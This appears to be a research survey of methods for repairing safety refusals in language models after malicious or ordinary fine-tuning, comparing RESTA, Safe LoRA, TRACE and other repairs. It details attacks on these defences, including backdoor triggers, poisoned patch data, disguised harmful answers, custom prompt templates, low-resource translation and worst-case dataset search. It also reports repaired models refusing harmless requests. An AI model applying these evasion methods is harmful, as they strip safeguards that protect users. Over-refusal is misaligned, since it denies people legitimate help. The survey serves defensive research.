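However, the proof does not need the low-rank assumption. Since ℓ is the largest eigenvalue H can have, gᵀHg is at most ℓ‖g‖², with no factor of r. This simpler bound gives the standard convergence result for gradient descent, which is stronger and holds whether or not the curvature is low-rank. Neither result includes the number of weights, because the proof takes ℓ and μ as given, but either could change as models grow.

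The theorem also covers only the loss on the training example. It therefore does not explain the more surprising result, that a model trained for a few steps to refuse one question then refuses hundreds of other requests.

Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters on 100 harmful examples each, and the repair converged within ten epochs in all three. It also converged within ten epochs when they fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter model on 10 or 1,000 harmful examples instead.

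This is reasonable evidence that a tenfold increase in size does not slow the repair within one model family. But Llama-2 dates from 2023. The size comparison also used only one type of damage, so it does not show how well larger models recover from the drift caused by harmless fine-tuning. GPT-4.1 is more recent, but OpenAI has not published its size, so its successful repair is little evidence of how the method scales.

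### A less successful retest

In July 2026 the developers of a competing repair, which adds a patch trained in advance to the weights, tested the one-example method as a baseline, and it did much worse than in the original experiments. On a Llama model with about 8 billion parameters, the safety rate after the repair was 100% for one harmful training set, 67% for another and 13% for a third. It was between 33% and 47% when the training data mixed harmful examples with an ordinary task. In the comparable mixed runs of the original experiments, with 100 harmful examples, Llama-3.1 had an ASR of 0% after repair, or a safety rate of 100%.

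The patch itself was nearly identical. The retest used the same question, and its refusal differed from the original by only a few words.

| | Original experiments | Retest |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful training data | 100 to 1,000 question-and-answer pairs | Three datasets: Shadow, PureBad and SafeRLHF |
| Length of harmful fine-tuning | Not stated | 5 to 30 epochs in a test of training length |
| Test requests | 330 from Qi and colleagues | StrongREJECT |
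| Judge | HarmBench classifier | Llama Guard for Llama, Qwen3Guard for Qwen |

*Set-ups of the two evaluations of the one-example repair.*

The two sets of figures are hard to compare directly because they used different test requests and judges. Those differences do not easily explain the spread within the retest, where the 100%, 67% and 13% results shared the same base model, test requests, judge and patch, and differed mainly in the harmful data. The lowest figure came from SafeRLHF, a collection of questions with safe and unsafe answers.

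A different scoring method can change the figures. Lee and colleagues scored 91,090 responses to harmful requests with Llama Guard and by searching for explicit refusals, and the two methods disagreed on 9,653 of them, about 11%. In most of these cases, Llama Guard rated a response safe although it contained no refusal. *Lost in Refusal* (Nikkumbh, Kang and Pham, 2026) found the opposite error, a classifier that overcounted unsafe answers. After harmless fine-tuning of a small multilingual model, Qwen3Guard reported a large rise in unsafe Korean answers. Three outside readers, who did not know which model had written each answer, also found a rise, but only about 40% to 75% as large. Errors like these could account for part of the gap, but probably not for a safety rate of 13%.

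The length of the harmful fine-tuning is a more plausible cause. In the retest, the repaired Qwen model's safety rate on the Shadow data was already low, at 36%, after 5 epochs of harmful fine-tuning, and it fell to 23% after 30 epochs.

The size of the correction may also matter. With an Adam-type optimiser, each update moves a weight by roughly the learning rate, so ten updates at 2 × 10⁻⁵ can move it by only about 2 × 10⁻⁴. The retest's default learning rate for training was 5 × 10⁻⁵, and a long fine-tune at that rate could move the weights much further than ten small updates can bring them back. The retest's developers also suspect that some repairs fail because their corrections are too small. If so, a provider could keep training on the patch until refusals returned, but this would be more likely to harm performance on the customer's task.

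The retest also has a weakness, because its developers were promoting a different method and may have put less effort into tuning this one. Running both harmful datasets and both judges on the same repaired models would settle much of the disagreement. For now, a provider using the one-example repair would need to test each model afterwards, because the same repair can restore nearly all refusals in one model and very few in another.

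### Effects on the customer's task

The retest mostly confirmed that the repair leaves the customer's task intact. After harmless fine-tuning, the repair changed Llama's score from 51% to 50% on chat summaries and from 55% to 56% on maths problems, but it cut accuracy on database queries from 81% to 19%.

Zhang and colleagues saw no loss on the same kind of data, but they used a more forgiving measure. They counted how many words a query shared with the correct one, while the retest compared the structure of the two queries. The difference in measures cannot fully explain the conflicting results, because performance in the retest fell by only one point when the database examples were mixed with harmful ones. The large drop could be an accident of one run. A customer would still have received a model that failed at its main job, so the provider should check task performance as well as safety.

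Using more safety examples does not clearly improve the repair. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned three models on database queries mixed with harmful data, then repaired them with increasing numbers of safety examples. The extra examples barely lowered the attack success rate, while performance on the database task dropped noticeably, so Zhang and colleagues recommend using just one. If the batch size stayed the same, more examples also meant more weight updates, so the drop may come from longer training rather than the examples themselves. Guo and colleagues used up to 50 examples and found little effect on most benchmarks.

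*The Art of (Mis)alignment* (2026) compares several methods of retraining a model for safety. Direct preference optimisation generally restored the most safety but made the model less useful. Some other methods, including LoRA, increased unsafe behaviour in models that already had strong safeguards. A provider that repairs every customer's model by default could therefore make some of them less safe, since many will have little or nothing wrong with them.

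### Refusals of harmless requests

A repaired model may also refuse requests it should answer, which researchers call over-refusal. A typical test asks harmless questions that contain alarming words, such as "How do I kill a computer process?" Zhang and colleagues discuss over-refusal only in the experiment that varied the strength α. Their other tests cover general knowledge, open-ended conversation and the customer's task. These would reveal a model that refused everything, but not one that was too cautious about questions that merely sound dangerous.

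*Safety Direction Adapter* (Han and Takahashi, 2026) reviewed similar repairs and found that papers on them rarely report over-refusal or general ability together with ASR. The July retest did not measure over-refusal either.

Training on refusals alone can make a model refuse harmless requests. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Offset Learning*, trained Llama-3.1-8B on 1,000 harmless instructions that they had reworded to sound suspicious. When every training answer was the same refusal, ASR was 0%, but the model also refused all 200 ordinary harmless requests in a separate test. With 154 different refusals, ASR was again 0%, and the model refused 66.5% of the harmless requests, compared with 3% before training. These runs took 300 weight updates and did not start from a damaged model, so they are much more extreme than a ten-update repair.

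Nikkumbh and colleagues studied a case closer to normal use. They added 47 refusals to about 1,800 harmless training examples and measured over-refusal on 250 harmless English prompts written to look unsafe. The original model refused 9.6% of these prompts. It refused 6% to 7% after fine-tuning without the added refusals and 13% to 15% after fine-tuning with them. Including each refusal once raised over-refusal about as much as including it five times. The refusals were added during fine-tuning to prevent safety loss rather than afterward to repair it, but the results show that a few dozen refusals can make a model noticeably more cautious than it was originally.

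The wording of the patch may contribute to false refusals. Minji Kim and Hyounghun Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, separated typical safety answers into a stock refusal and an explanation. Training on the stock refusals made models react to risky-sounding words, while leaving them out reduced false refusals without making models less safe. The answer in the one-example patch is a stock refusal and a brief instruction to follow security guidelines, with almost no explanation.

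Some of that wording seems to carry over into the repaired model. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, the original Llama-3.1 declined a request about making a bomb and explained the danger and the legal consequences. The repaired model replied with a short apology and an instruction to "follow safety guidelines", nearly the same words as the patch. This makes little difference for a clearly harmful request, but if the model wrongly refused a harmless question, such as one about medication doses or network security, the user would not learn from such a reply what the problem was or how to rephrase the question.

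## Repair by editing the weights

A provider that has both the original model and the customer's fine-tuned copy can calculate exactly how much the fine-tuning changed each weight. It can then use those changes to work out a correction and apply it without further training. This often takes only seconds, and the provider can do much of the work in advance. The main difficulty is deciding how large the correction should be. A model trained on harmful data needs a large correction, but one that large can ruin a model trained on ordinary data.

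### The safety vector

The simplest correction uses task arithmetic, which treats the difference between two models' weights as something one can add to a third model. Bhardwaj, Do and Poria (2024), in *Language Models are Homer Simpson!*, applied this idea to refusals and called their method RESTA. They subtracted the weights of an unsafe model from those of the safety-trained original:

v = θ_safe − θ_unsafe

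The result, v, is the safety vector. An obvious choice for θ_unsafe would be the model as it was before safety training. But that training usually makes a model more helpful as well as safer, so the difference would contain both changes. Bhardwaj and colleagues instead made an unsafe copy on purpose, by fine-tuning the original on 100 harmful questions with harmful answers. They then added the safety vector to the customer's fine-tuned weights, θ_ft, at a strength λ:

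θ_repaired = θ_ft + λv

The method assumes that fine-tuning makes two changes at once. It teaches the model the task, and it moves the model some distance s backwards along v. If θ_ideal is the model with the task learned and no safety lost, then:

θ_repaired = θ_ideal − (s − λ)v

The repair is exact when λ equals s. A smaller λ leaves some of the safety loss in place, and a larger one pushes the model past its original position.

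Suppose a model has three weights. The first two affect refusals, and the customer's task requires changing only the third. An honest customer's fine-tuning moves the model back by s = 0.5, and a malicious customer's moves it back by s = 2.

| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.50 | −0.20 | 0.80 |
| Unsafe copy | 0.30 | −0.10 | 0.80 |
| Safety vector v | 0.20 | −0.10 | 0 |
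| Honest customer's model | 0.40 | −0.15 | 1.00 |
| Honest customer's model, λ = 0.5 | 0.50 | −0.20 | 1.00 |
| Honest customer's model, λ = 2 | 0.80 | −0.35 | 1.00 |
| Malicious customer's model | 0.10 | 0 | 0.80 |
| Malicious customer's model, λ = 0.5 | 0.20 | −0.05 | 0.80 |
| Malicious customer's model, λ = 2 | 0.50 | −0.20 | 0.80 |

*An invented example of adding a safety vector at two strengths.*

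With λ = 0.5, the first two weights of the honest customer's model return to their original values and the third keeps what it learned, but the malicious customer's model recovers only a quarter of what it lost. With λ = 2, the malicious customer's model recovers completely, but the honest customer's first weight ends up three times as far from its original value as it was before the repair. In a real model, refusals and the task depend on many of the same weights, so overshooting can also hurt performance on the task.

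### Results for RESTA

Bhardwaj and colleagues tested RESTA on Llama-2-7B-Chat after fine-tuning it on five harmless datasets: general instructions in English, Chinese and Hindi, computer code, and maths problems. They used λ = 0.5 throughout and had GPT-4 judge the responses. Averaged over three sets of harmful requests, RESTA reduced the share of harmful responses from 18.6% to 5.1% in models tuned with LoRA and similar lightweight methods, and from 9.2% to 1.5% in models tuned with full-parameter fine-tuning. The original model's share was about 1.5% on each set. RESTA also lowered task scores by an average of about 2.4% with LoRA and 0.5% with full fine-tuning.

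The LoRA result comes from a variant that also deletes a random 30% of the customer's weight changes and enlarges the rest to compensate, though this step made little difference. LoRA did more damage than full-parameter fine-tuning here, whereas Cao and colleagues found the reverse in newer models.

The repair worked less well in other languages. On harmful requests in Vietnamese, the models fine-tuned with LoRA gave harmful responses 53.6% of the time before the repair and 27.4% after it, compared with 10.2% for the original model. This may be partly because Bhardwaj and colleagues had built the safety vector from English questions.

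These were good results for a method that needs only one addition per weight, but all five datasets were harmless. RESTA did worse in later tests with harmful data. In *LSSF*, Zhou, Qiu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B to sort questions by topic, with harmful examples mixed into the training data. RESTA then cut the model's accuracy from 63% to 25%, and the model still refused only 33% of the harmful requests in AdvBench. Qwen2.5-7B did much better in the same test, refusing 94% of the requests while its accuracy fell from 68% to 63%.

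### One strength for every customer

A provider does not know which customers are malicious, so it would have to choose one repair strength λ for all of them or test every model separately. Li, He and colleagues (2026) measured the drawbacks of a shared strength in *TRACE*, the July study that also retested the one-example repair. They fine-tuned one copy of a model on 500 harmful examples, to represent a malicious customer, and another on summaries of chat conversations, to represent an honest one. They then repaired both copies at the same strength and gradually increased it.

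Strengthening RESTA raised the safety rate of the malicious customer's model from 10.5% to 74.4%. It also cut the honest customer's task accuracy, measured here by the word overlap between the model's summaries and reference summaries, from 50.4% to 6.3%. Li and colleagues extended each sweep until safety or accuracy reached an extreme, and no provider would choose the strongest setting. Even at that setting, about a quarter of harmful requests drew an unsafe answer, so none of the strengths they tried would have been acceptable for both customers.

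Malicious customers also differ in how much harmful data they upload. At λ = 1, RESTA brought Llama-3.1-8B to a safety rate of 99% after training on a harmful dataset of 100 examples, but to only 15% after 500 examples and 8% after 1,000. All three runs lasted five epochs, so the larger datasets also meant more weight updates. In the formula, s probably grew with the amount of harmful training while λ stayed the same. A malicious customer might therefore defeat a fixed λ by uploading more data.

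The problem also arises when all the customers are honest. *SafeTune* (Seth, Sadhu and colleagues, 2026) compared repairs on 16 harmless fine-tunes of four models, using the average refusal rate on seven sets of harmful requests. Its safety vector was the difference between the original model and a copy with extra safety training. Training Llama-3.1-8B on maths lowered its refusal rate only from 80% to 78%, and adding the vector raised it to 97%, above the original rate. Training Llama-3.2-3B on code lowered its refusal rate from 78% to 14%, and adding the vector raised it to 68%, still below the original rate.

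A provider could instead test several correction strengths on each model and choose the best. Seth and colleagues did this for a medical assistant, a copy of Llama-3.2-3B fine-tuned on 8,000 consultations between patients and doctors. The fine-tuning had cut refusals on the HarmBench safety benchmark from 87.0% to 57.5%. Adding their safety vector at full strength cut refusals further, to 13.5%, and lowered accuracy on medical exam questions from about 51% to 20.7%. At a strength of 0.2, refusals rose to 72.0%, recovering about half of the loss, and accuracy was 50.0%. RESTA, which they calibrated separately, raised refusals on HarmBench only to 60.0%, lowered them on AdvBench and reduced medical accuracy by four points.

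Calibration also takes time for every model, and it requires a good test of the customer's task, which the provider may not have.

### More selective edits

Many other methods try to reduce the trade-off by changing only the weights, or the directions in weight space, that matter most for refusals.

#### Projecting the customer's update

Safe LoRA, a method from 2024, edits the customer's weight changes instead of adding a safety vector to them. As *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration in LLMs Fine-Tuning* describes it, Safe LoRA defines a set of safe directions from the difference between an aligned model and an unaligned one. If the customer's update departs strongly from these directions, the method projects the update onto them, which keeps the part that lies along them and discards the rest. The discarded part can include changes that the task needs. In *Separate the Wheat from the Chaff*,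 Wu, Lu and colleagues (2024) report that after full-parameter fine-tuning of Llama-2 on maths problems, Safe LoRA raised the safety rate from 80.1% to 99.9% but cut maths accuracy from 43.1% to 22.6%. In the same test, RESTA reached 99.3% safety with 41.9% accuracy.

Safe Delta, from 2025, also suppresses the parts of an update that threaten safety. Li and colleagues tested it on six fine-tunes that mixed harmful examples with an ordinary task, and the safety rate was at least 98% in all six. But in one of them, Llama's accuracy on maths problems fell from 40% to 2%. The effect on the task was hard to predict, since Qwen's accuracy rose from 59% to 78% with the same mix of data. Li and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning had weakened Qwen's original maths ability and that the repair restored some of it.

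Safe Delta did much worse when the fine-tuning data were entirely harmful, leaving Llama with safety rates of 12% to 18%. Li and colleagues think this is because the method acts only on large updates, and harmful data alone produce a smaller update than harmful data combined with task data. If so, Safe Delta would be weakest against a customer who uploads a small amount of harmful data and nothing else.

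#### Removing or resetting weights

In *Antidote*, Huang, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2024) tried to find the weights most responsible for harmful answers and set them to zero. They scored each weight by multiplying its absolute value by the size of its input, averaged over 2,000 harmful examples, and by default removed the top 20%. In Llama-2-7B, this lowered the average share of harmful responses from 73.5% to 60.9%, while task accuracy fell by two points. The method did not help when the customer's data contained no harmful examples.

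Antidote also has a strength setting, the share of weights it removes. Raising this share from 1% to 25% reduced harmful responses from 73.6% to 57.0%, but also reduced task accuracy from 95.0% to 80.1%. Antidote uses no safety vector, but it has the same trade-off as RESTA.

Wu and colleagues reset weights to their original values instead of setting them to zero. Their method, IRR, first finds the weights whose changes have the opposite sign to the safety vector. It then ranks these weights by how strongly the probability of a refusal depends on each one, and resets the highest-ranked. In the three-weight example, the honest customer's first two changes oppose the safety vector. If only the first weight ranked high enough, IRR would return it to 0.50 and leave the second at −0.15.

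The task may have needed some of the changes that IRR undoes, so the method then adjusts the remaining weights to compensate. It calculates the adjustment from the curvature of the loss, using a technique first developed for shrinking neural networks. On the maths fine-tune of Llama-2, IRR reached a safety rate of 99.6% with 42.9% accuracy, almost equal to the 43.1% before the repair. After fine-tuning on code, it raised safety from 70.0% to 99.0% and left the score on a programming test nearly unchanged, whereas RESTA cut that score from 19.0% to 14.9%. But these customers were honest, so the results do not show whether IRR could repair a malicious customer's model at the same setting.

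#### Low-rank repair

Zhou and colleagues keep the safety vector but remove the parts of it that seem unrelated to refusals. They run 128 harmful prompts with refusals through the original model and record the output of each layer's weight matrix. Singular value decomposition then gives the main directions U in which those outputs vary. Multiplying the safety vector by UUᵀ keeps only the part of it that lies in those directions:

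θ_repaired = θ_ft + α UUᵀ v

The method, LSSF, chooses the number of directions separately for each matrix and can give extra weight to the strongest ones. On the topic-sorting task where RESTA had cut Llama's accuracy to 25%, LSSF kept it at 64% and raised refusals on AdvBench from 4% to 100%. After full-parameter fine-tuning on medical questions, a score for similarity to reference answers fell from 0.44 to 0.42 with LSSF and to 0.18 with RESTA.

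LSSF assumes that the directions important for refusals are largely separate from those important for other abilities. Seth and colleagues point out that researchers dispute this, citing a 2025 study that found no clean linear separation between safety and capability updates. LSSF's results suggest that the directions are separate enough for some tasks, but they give less reason for confidence about tasks that involve dangerous subjects, such as screening messages for threats.

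*Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining*, a preprint from November 2026, takes a similar approach, copying a single "refusal direction" from the original model into the fine-tuned one. It builds on an earlier finding that deleting this direction from a model's weights makes the model comply with harmful requests.

#### Curvature-aware repair

*Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration* poses the problem as one of making harmful answers as unlikely as possible while letting the loss on ordinary examples rise by at most a small amount. An approximate solution is the update:

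Δθ = H⁻¹ ∇L_harm

Here ∇L_harm is the direction that raises the loss on harmful answers fastest, and H describes how sharply the loss on ordinary examples curves around the current weights. Multiplying by the inverse of H makes the steps small for weights that the customer's task is sensitive to. If the gradient is equally large for two weights, but the task loss curves 100 times more sharply along the first, the method changes the first a hundredth as much as the second, ignoring interactions between them. Since H is far too large to calculate for a whole language model, the method approximates it and edits only the LoRA matrices.

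After LoRA fine-tuning of Llama-3.1-8B on Dolly, the repair cut harmful responses from 25.5% to 3.0%, close to the original model's 1.4%. With Safe LoRA, the rate in the same test was 11.0%. The repair raised task loss only from 1.2 to 1.3. But the restored refusals were easier to bypass than the original ones, a weakness that direct requests alone may not reveal. When the researchers forced each answer to begin with four tokens that did not refuse, the attack success rate was 47.4% for the original model, 78.4% after fine-tuning and 63.0% after the repair.

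### TRACE: training one patch for many models

Li and colleagues address the strength problem with TRACE, a method that trains a patch to work on a series of increasingly unsafe models, rather than calculating a safety vector from a single unsafe model. The provider trains the patch once for each original model and then adds it to every customer's fine-tune of that model.

The patch φ is a LoRA addition of rank 64 that starts at zero. To train it, the provider uses 5,000 harmful examples and 5,000 ordinary instructions from public datasets, and alternates between two steps:

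1. Corrupt the model. With the patch switched off, make one update to all the model's weights, using a batch of harmful questions with harmful answers and a batch of ordinary instructions:

   θ_t = θ_{t−1} − η_θ ∇_θ L(θ_{t−1}; harmful answers, ordinary answers)

2. Train the patch. Freeze the corrupted weights, switch the patch on and update only the patch, using refusals of the harmful questions together with the ordinary instructions:

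   φ_t = φ_{t−1} − η_φ ∇_φ L(θ_t + φ_{t−1}; refusals, ordinary answers)

The model therefore becomes a little less safe before each update to the patch, and the patch has to keep working as the damage grows. After ten passes through the data, the provider discards the corrupted model and keeps the patch. Once a customer's fine-tuning has finished, the provider deploys θ_ft + φ, without needing to choose a strength for the patch or do any further training.

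Preparing the patch took about 21 minutes for Llama-3.1-8B, and adding it to a customer's model took 0.4 seconds. RESTA took a little over two minutes to prepare, but 6.7 seconds to add to each model because its safety vector covers every weight.

#### Results

Li and colleagues tested TRACE on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3.5-9B after full-parameter fine-tuning. The safety rate was 100% in all six cases where the customer's data were entirely harmful, and between 94% and 100% in the six that mixed harmful examples with an ordinary task. Across the harmless and mixed datasets, task accuracy stayed within 1.7 points of its level without repair.

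| Repair | Safety, harmful data only | Safety, maths and harmful data | Maths accuracy | Chat summary score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 12 | 40 | 47 |
| RESTA | 15 | 21 | 43 | 48 |
| Safe LoRA | 8 | 92 | 33 | 8 |
| Safe Delta | 12 | 98 | 2 | 37 |
| TRACE | 100 | 100 | 40 | 47 |

*Results (%) for Llama-3.1-8B, from Li and colleagues. The harmful data are the 500 examples described above. Both task scores come from models trained on the task and harmful examples together.*

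The patch still worked when harmful training was extended to 30 epochs. The lowest safety rate was 98.7%, about 75 points above the next best method in that case, and task accuracy stayed within 1.6 points of its unrepaired level. In the comparison of one honest and one malicious customer, TRACE reached 99.7% safety for the malicious customer and kept the honest customer's score at 50.4%.

Most of this improvement seems to come from the patch rather than how the provider adds it. When Li and colleagues replaced RESTA's safety vector with the TRACE patch and varied λ again, they reached 97.8% safety with an honest customer's score of 46.3%, compared with 74.4% and 6.3% for RESTA's own vector.

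#### Why one patch can suit different customers

In the three-weight example, no fixed addition could return both customers' models to their original weights. TRACE does not need to restore the weights, because a model's behaviour does not change in proportion to them. A model refuses when its refusing first words score higher than its compliant ones, so a patch only has to raise the refusing words' scores far enough on harmful requests. Raising them much further than necessary does no harm, provided that the patch has little effect on other requests. Li and colleagues similarly conjecture that the patch works by dominating the harmful change, however large that change is.

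Tests of simpler versions fit this explanation and show that the patch had to be trained across many levels of damage. On a damaged model with a safety rate of 9.6%, a patch trained only on the original model raised the rate to 16.0%, and one trained only on the most corrupted model left it at 9.0%. The full method raised it to 100%.

The ordinary instructions mattered just as much. When Li and colleagues left them out of either step, the patched model repeated the same few tokens. Its score on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, fell from 68.3 to 24.7, which is about the level of guessing. With the full method, the score was 68.0.

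#### How far to trust the safety rates

The main results probably overstate how unsafe the models were before the repair. Li and colleagues also had GPT-5.6 Luna, a much newer language model, score responses after three kinds of harmful fine-tuning. By its scoring, the unrepaired model refused 58% of harmful requests after training on the 500 harmful examples. The main results use specialised safety classifiers, which gave safety rates of 10% for Llama and 5% for Qwen after the same training. The classifiers may also have treated gibberish as unsafe, since the Llama model that only repeated tokens had a safety rate of about 5%.

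This problem does not change the conclusion that TRACE works. With GPT-5.6 Luna as the judge, the repaired models refused between 94% and 100% of harmful requests, and their few remaining answers were rated almost harmless. But the improvement on the 500-example dataset was from 58% to 96%, much smaller than the main figures imply. Some of the competing repairs may also have done better than their reported safety rates suggest, but Li and colleagues did not publish the newer judge's scores for them.

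A more serious gap is over-refusal. Every refusal in TRACE's training data is the same sentence, "Sorry, I cannot assist with that request." Wang and colleagues found that training on a single repeated refusal could make a model refuse every ordinary request in a test. TRACE also trains on ordinary instructions, and its task scores show that it avoids this extreme. But as with the one-example repair, those scores would not reveal milder over-refusal. Li and colleagues say they aimed to restore behaviour on clearly harmful and clearly harmless requests, and leave ambiguous ones to future work. If the patch works by pushing strongly towards refusal, honest customers would be most likely to notice over-refusal on ambiguous requests.

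Li and colleagues also tested only two models, both of 8 to 9 billion parameters, and varied the length of the harmful training but not its learning rate. They assume that customers never see the weights or the patch, and did not test an adversary who designs the training to counter the patch.

*HyperSafe* (2026), also from July, makes a separate patch for each fine-tuned model. It records the model's internal activity on a set of test inputs, and a second network uses this record to generate a small safety add-on, leaving the model's own weights unchanged. On Qwen2-7B and Llama-3-8B, this reduced harmful responses from between 19% and 31% to below 1%, and task accuracy stayed within 1% of its previous level on average. Those starting rates are much lower than the ones for TRACE's malicious customers, so the results do not show whether HyperSafe would work on models with that much damage.

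## When an adversary supplies the training data

An adversary who knows that a provider will repair the model can choose training data whose effects are hard to repair. Most of the tests described so far don't measure this, because they used harmful data that researchers had collected for other purposes. A repair that passes them may still fail against an adversary who plans for it.

### What the adversary controls

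Let θ be the original weights, d the customer's data, F the provider's fine-tuning procedure and R the repair. The only model the customer can use is:

R(F(θ, d))

An adversary who controls the training data chooses d and usually a few settings, but never holds the fine-tuned weights F(θ, d) and cannot skip R, the repair step. Li and colleagues state these assumptions for TRACE, their patch trained in advance. The customer picks the data, the number of epochs and the learning rate. The provider offers the finished model only through "black-box inference APIs", which return answers to prompts, and "does not release the hosted weights or the patch". TRACE depends on this secrecy, because anyone who held both the patch and the repaired weights could subtract the patch to undo the repair.

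The adversary's problem is to find the data that leave the repaired model as harmful as possible:

max over d of E_Q[ harm(R(F(θ, d)), x) ]

Here x is a request, and Q is the range of requests the adversary plans to send. Published safety rates measure something easier, the average result on a standard set of requests for a few training datasets the researchers chose. An adversary can pick the worst dataset instead of a typical one and send requests unlike any in the standard set.

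How well a repair works can depend heavily on the dataset used for fine-tuning. When Li and colleagues retested the one-example repair on Qwen3.5-9B, the safety rate after repair was 53% for one harmful dataset, 36% for another and 2% for a third. The average is about 30%, but an adversary would use the third dataset, for which the safety rate was 2% with or without the repair. TRACE reached 100% on all three, so choosing among them would not help an adversary against it.

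An adversary can also search for bad data by trial and error, submitting a job, questioning the repaired model and trying again. Li and colleagues mention this strategy but leave it out of their threat model because they expect it to be prohibitively expensive. The price depends on the job. The attack by Qi and colleagues cost less than $0.20, whereas fine-tunes through OpenAI's service cost an average of $120 each in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents* (Egler, Schulman and Carlini, 2025). At those prices, a hundred attempts would cost from under $20 to about $12,000, and a well-funded group could afford even the higher figure.

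The provider has some advantages too. It applies the repair after the adversary has committed to the data, and it can keep the details of the repair secret or change them between jobs. It may also notice a customer who submits many similar jobs.

### Backdoors, a poisoned patch and disguised answers

Zhang and colleagues tested their one-example repair on several kinds of malicious data. One kind planted a backdoor, which makes a model behave harmfully only when a request contains a trigger the adversary chose. Another trained the model to give a harmful answer to the question used in the repair. Others disguised harmful answers with a safe-sounding opening or a misleading ending.

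| Training data | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 1.5 | 23.6 | 12.1 |
| "Obedient agent" examples | 84.5 → 0 | 81.8 → 15.5 | 90.3 → 9.7 |
| Backdoor, tested without the trigger | 12.4 → 0 | 45.5 → 15.5 | 58.2 → 9.1 |
| Backdoor, tested with the trigger | 92.7 → 0 | 82.4 → 18.2 | 92.7 → 10.6 |
| Poisoned patch question | 95.8 → 0 | 98.5 → 16.4 | 100 → 10.3 |
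| Harmful answers with a safe-sounding opening | 96.4 → 0 | 100 → 19.2 | 100 → 11.0 |
| Harmful answers with a misleading ending | 98.3 → 0 | 100 → 22.8 | 100 → 11.6 |

*ASR (%) after malicious fine-tuning and after the one-example repair, from Zhang and colleagues.*

The repair brought every model below its original attack success rate (ASR). The backdoor results are the most informative because the repair removed most of the triggered behaviour without using any triggered examples. After the repair, the trigger still raised ASR by 2.7 points in Mistral and 1.5 points in Qwen, but these increases amount to only about nine and five requests out of 330 and could easily be chance.

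The backdoored Llama model also shows that an ordinary safety test, which doesn't include the trigger, can be misleading. Before the repair, the model complied with 12.4% of harmful requests without the trigger and 92.7% with it. In the same experiments, a Llama model fine-tuned on harmless database queries complied with 18.5%, so a provider that ran the ordinary test on both would have judged the backdoored model safer. The backdoors in Mistral and Qwen were much less well hidden, and an ordinary test would have raised suspicion about both.

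Only the attack that poisoned the patch question targeted the repair itself. The "obedient agent" data came from Qi and colleagues, and the disguised answers came from earlier work on a different defence. The attack on the patch was also mild. Zhang and colleagues added a single poisoned example to 100 ordinary harmful ones, which barely changed the results. The repair then trained the model ten times on the same question paired with a refusal, so the model had seen the refusal more recently. A provider could probably avoid this attack by keeping its patch secret, since several other general refusals worked about as well as the published one.

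These tests are encouraging, but nobody searched for data that would defeat the repair. Zhang and colleagues list principled defences against adaptive adversaries as future work. Li and colleagues also leave adaptive attacks on TRACE to future work, and their experiments include no backdoors.

### Later tests

No full adaptive test of either repair seems to have appeared by December 2026. Two later studies come closer by varying things an adversary could control.

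Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *SLDR*, assume an adversary who can submit data but has no access to weights or gradients. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B to classify film reviews, mixed in different proportions of harmful examples, and compared the one-example repair with their own method. More harmful data weakened the repair a little. As the harmful share rose from 30% to 100%, unsafe responses rose from 5.0% to 8.0% with the repair and from 29.3% to 36.7% without any repair.

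Changing the test requests made much more difference. With 10% harmful data, the one-example repair cut unsafe responses from 11.4% to 3.9% on requests from BeaverTails, the collection that also supplied the harmful training examples. On three other sets of harmful requests, the repaired model did worse than the unrepaired one:

| Test requests | No repair | One-example repair |
|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 11.4 | 3.9 |
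| DirectHarm4 | 15.8 | 22.5 |
| HarmBench | 12.5 | 17.5 |
| HEx-PHI | 11.0 | 15.5 |

*Unsafe responses (%) from Llama-3.1-8B, from Zhang, Yuan and colleagues.*

In the original experiments, repaired Llama models had a reported attack success rate of 0% on HEx-PHI, a set of 330 requests from Qi and colleagues. The two studies used different judges, and the developers of a competing method ran the retest. Still, a provider that had tested only on BeaverTails would have thought the repair had worked.

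Zhang, Yuan and colleagues propose a LoRA patch that stays off unless a request looks harmful. A detector compares the model's hidden state with those for known harmful and harmless requests, and switches the patch on if the state is closer to the harmful ones. This spares honest customers most of the side effects. Accuracy at sorting news articles was 72.7% with the patch always on and 84.3% when the detector controlled it. But an adversary can also attack the detector, because any harmful request it misses goes to the unpatched model. The customer's data also affect the hidden states that the detector uses. Translating harmful requests into a language with little training data defeated most of the protection, and 61.5% of responses were unsafe, compared with 66.8% without the patch.

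In *On-Policy Distillation for LLM Safety* (July 2026), Guo, Ma and colleagues tested repairs made without knowing the adversary's prompt template, the fixed text and formatting around each request. They fine-tuned three models on an ordinary task mixed with 1,500 harmful examples, using a minimal template, the model's own chat template or one the adversary wrote. They then repaired each model with the minimal or the chat template and measured the attack success rate (ASR) on 700 harmful requests.

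RESTA, which adds a safety vector to the weights, left Llama-2-7B-Chat with an attack success rate (ASR) between 2.3% and 66.9%, depending on which template the adversary trained with and which was used for repair and testing. The chat template is the most relevant for a fine-tuning service, which normally applies it to every request. When that template was used for both repair and testing, ASR after RESTA was 2.3% if the adversary had trained with the minimal template, 6.3% with the chat template and 47.6% with the custom one. In the custom-template case, a method that moves some of the fine-tuned weights back towards their original values left ASR even higher, at 84.0%. However, RESTA kept ASR below 15% for Qwen2.5 and below 8% for Gemma-2 in the same three cases.

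The paper's own method trains the damaged model to imitate the original model on harmful requests and the fine-tuned model on the customer's task. When the repair used the chat template, Llama-2's attack success rate (ASR) stayed between 2.1% and 2.4%, whichever template the adversary had used. More training data helped only slowly when the repair and test templates differed. After a repair with the minimal template, ASR under the chat template was 41.6% with 512 examples and 26.0% with 6,500.

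Guo, Ma and colleagues also retested their repaired Llama-2 models with the minimal template instead of the chat template. ASR rose from 2.4–30.9% to 19.7–42.3%. They conclude that the repairs depend on the prompt and do not durably change the model. This is too strong for some of the repairs, because the original model, before any attack, had an ASR of 18.6% with the minimal template. Their own method's ASR was only about one point higher, and RESTA's was five to six points higher. For these two repairs, most of the rebound reflects a weakness that Llama-2 already had. A customer may not be able to replace a service's chat template but can usually write a system prompt, so a provider should at least test repaired models with several system prompts.

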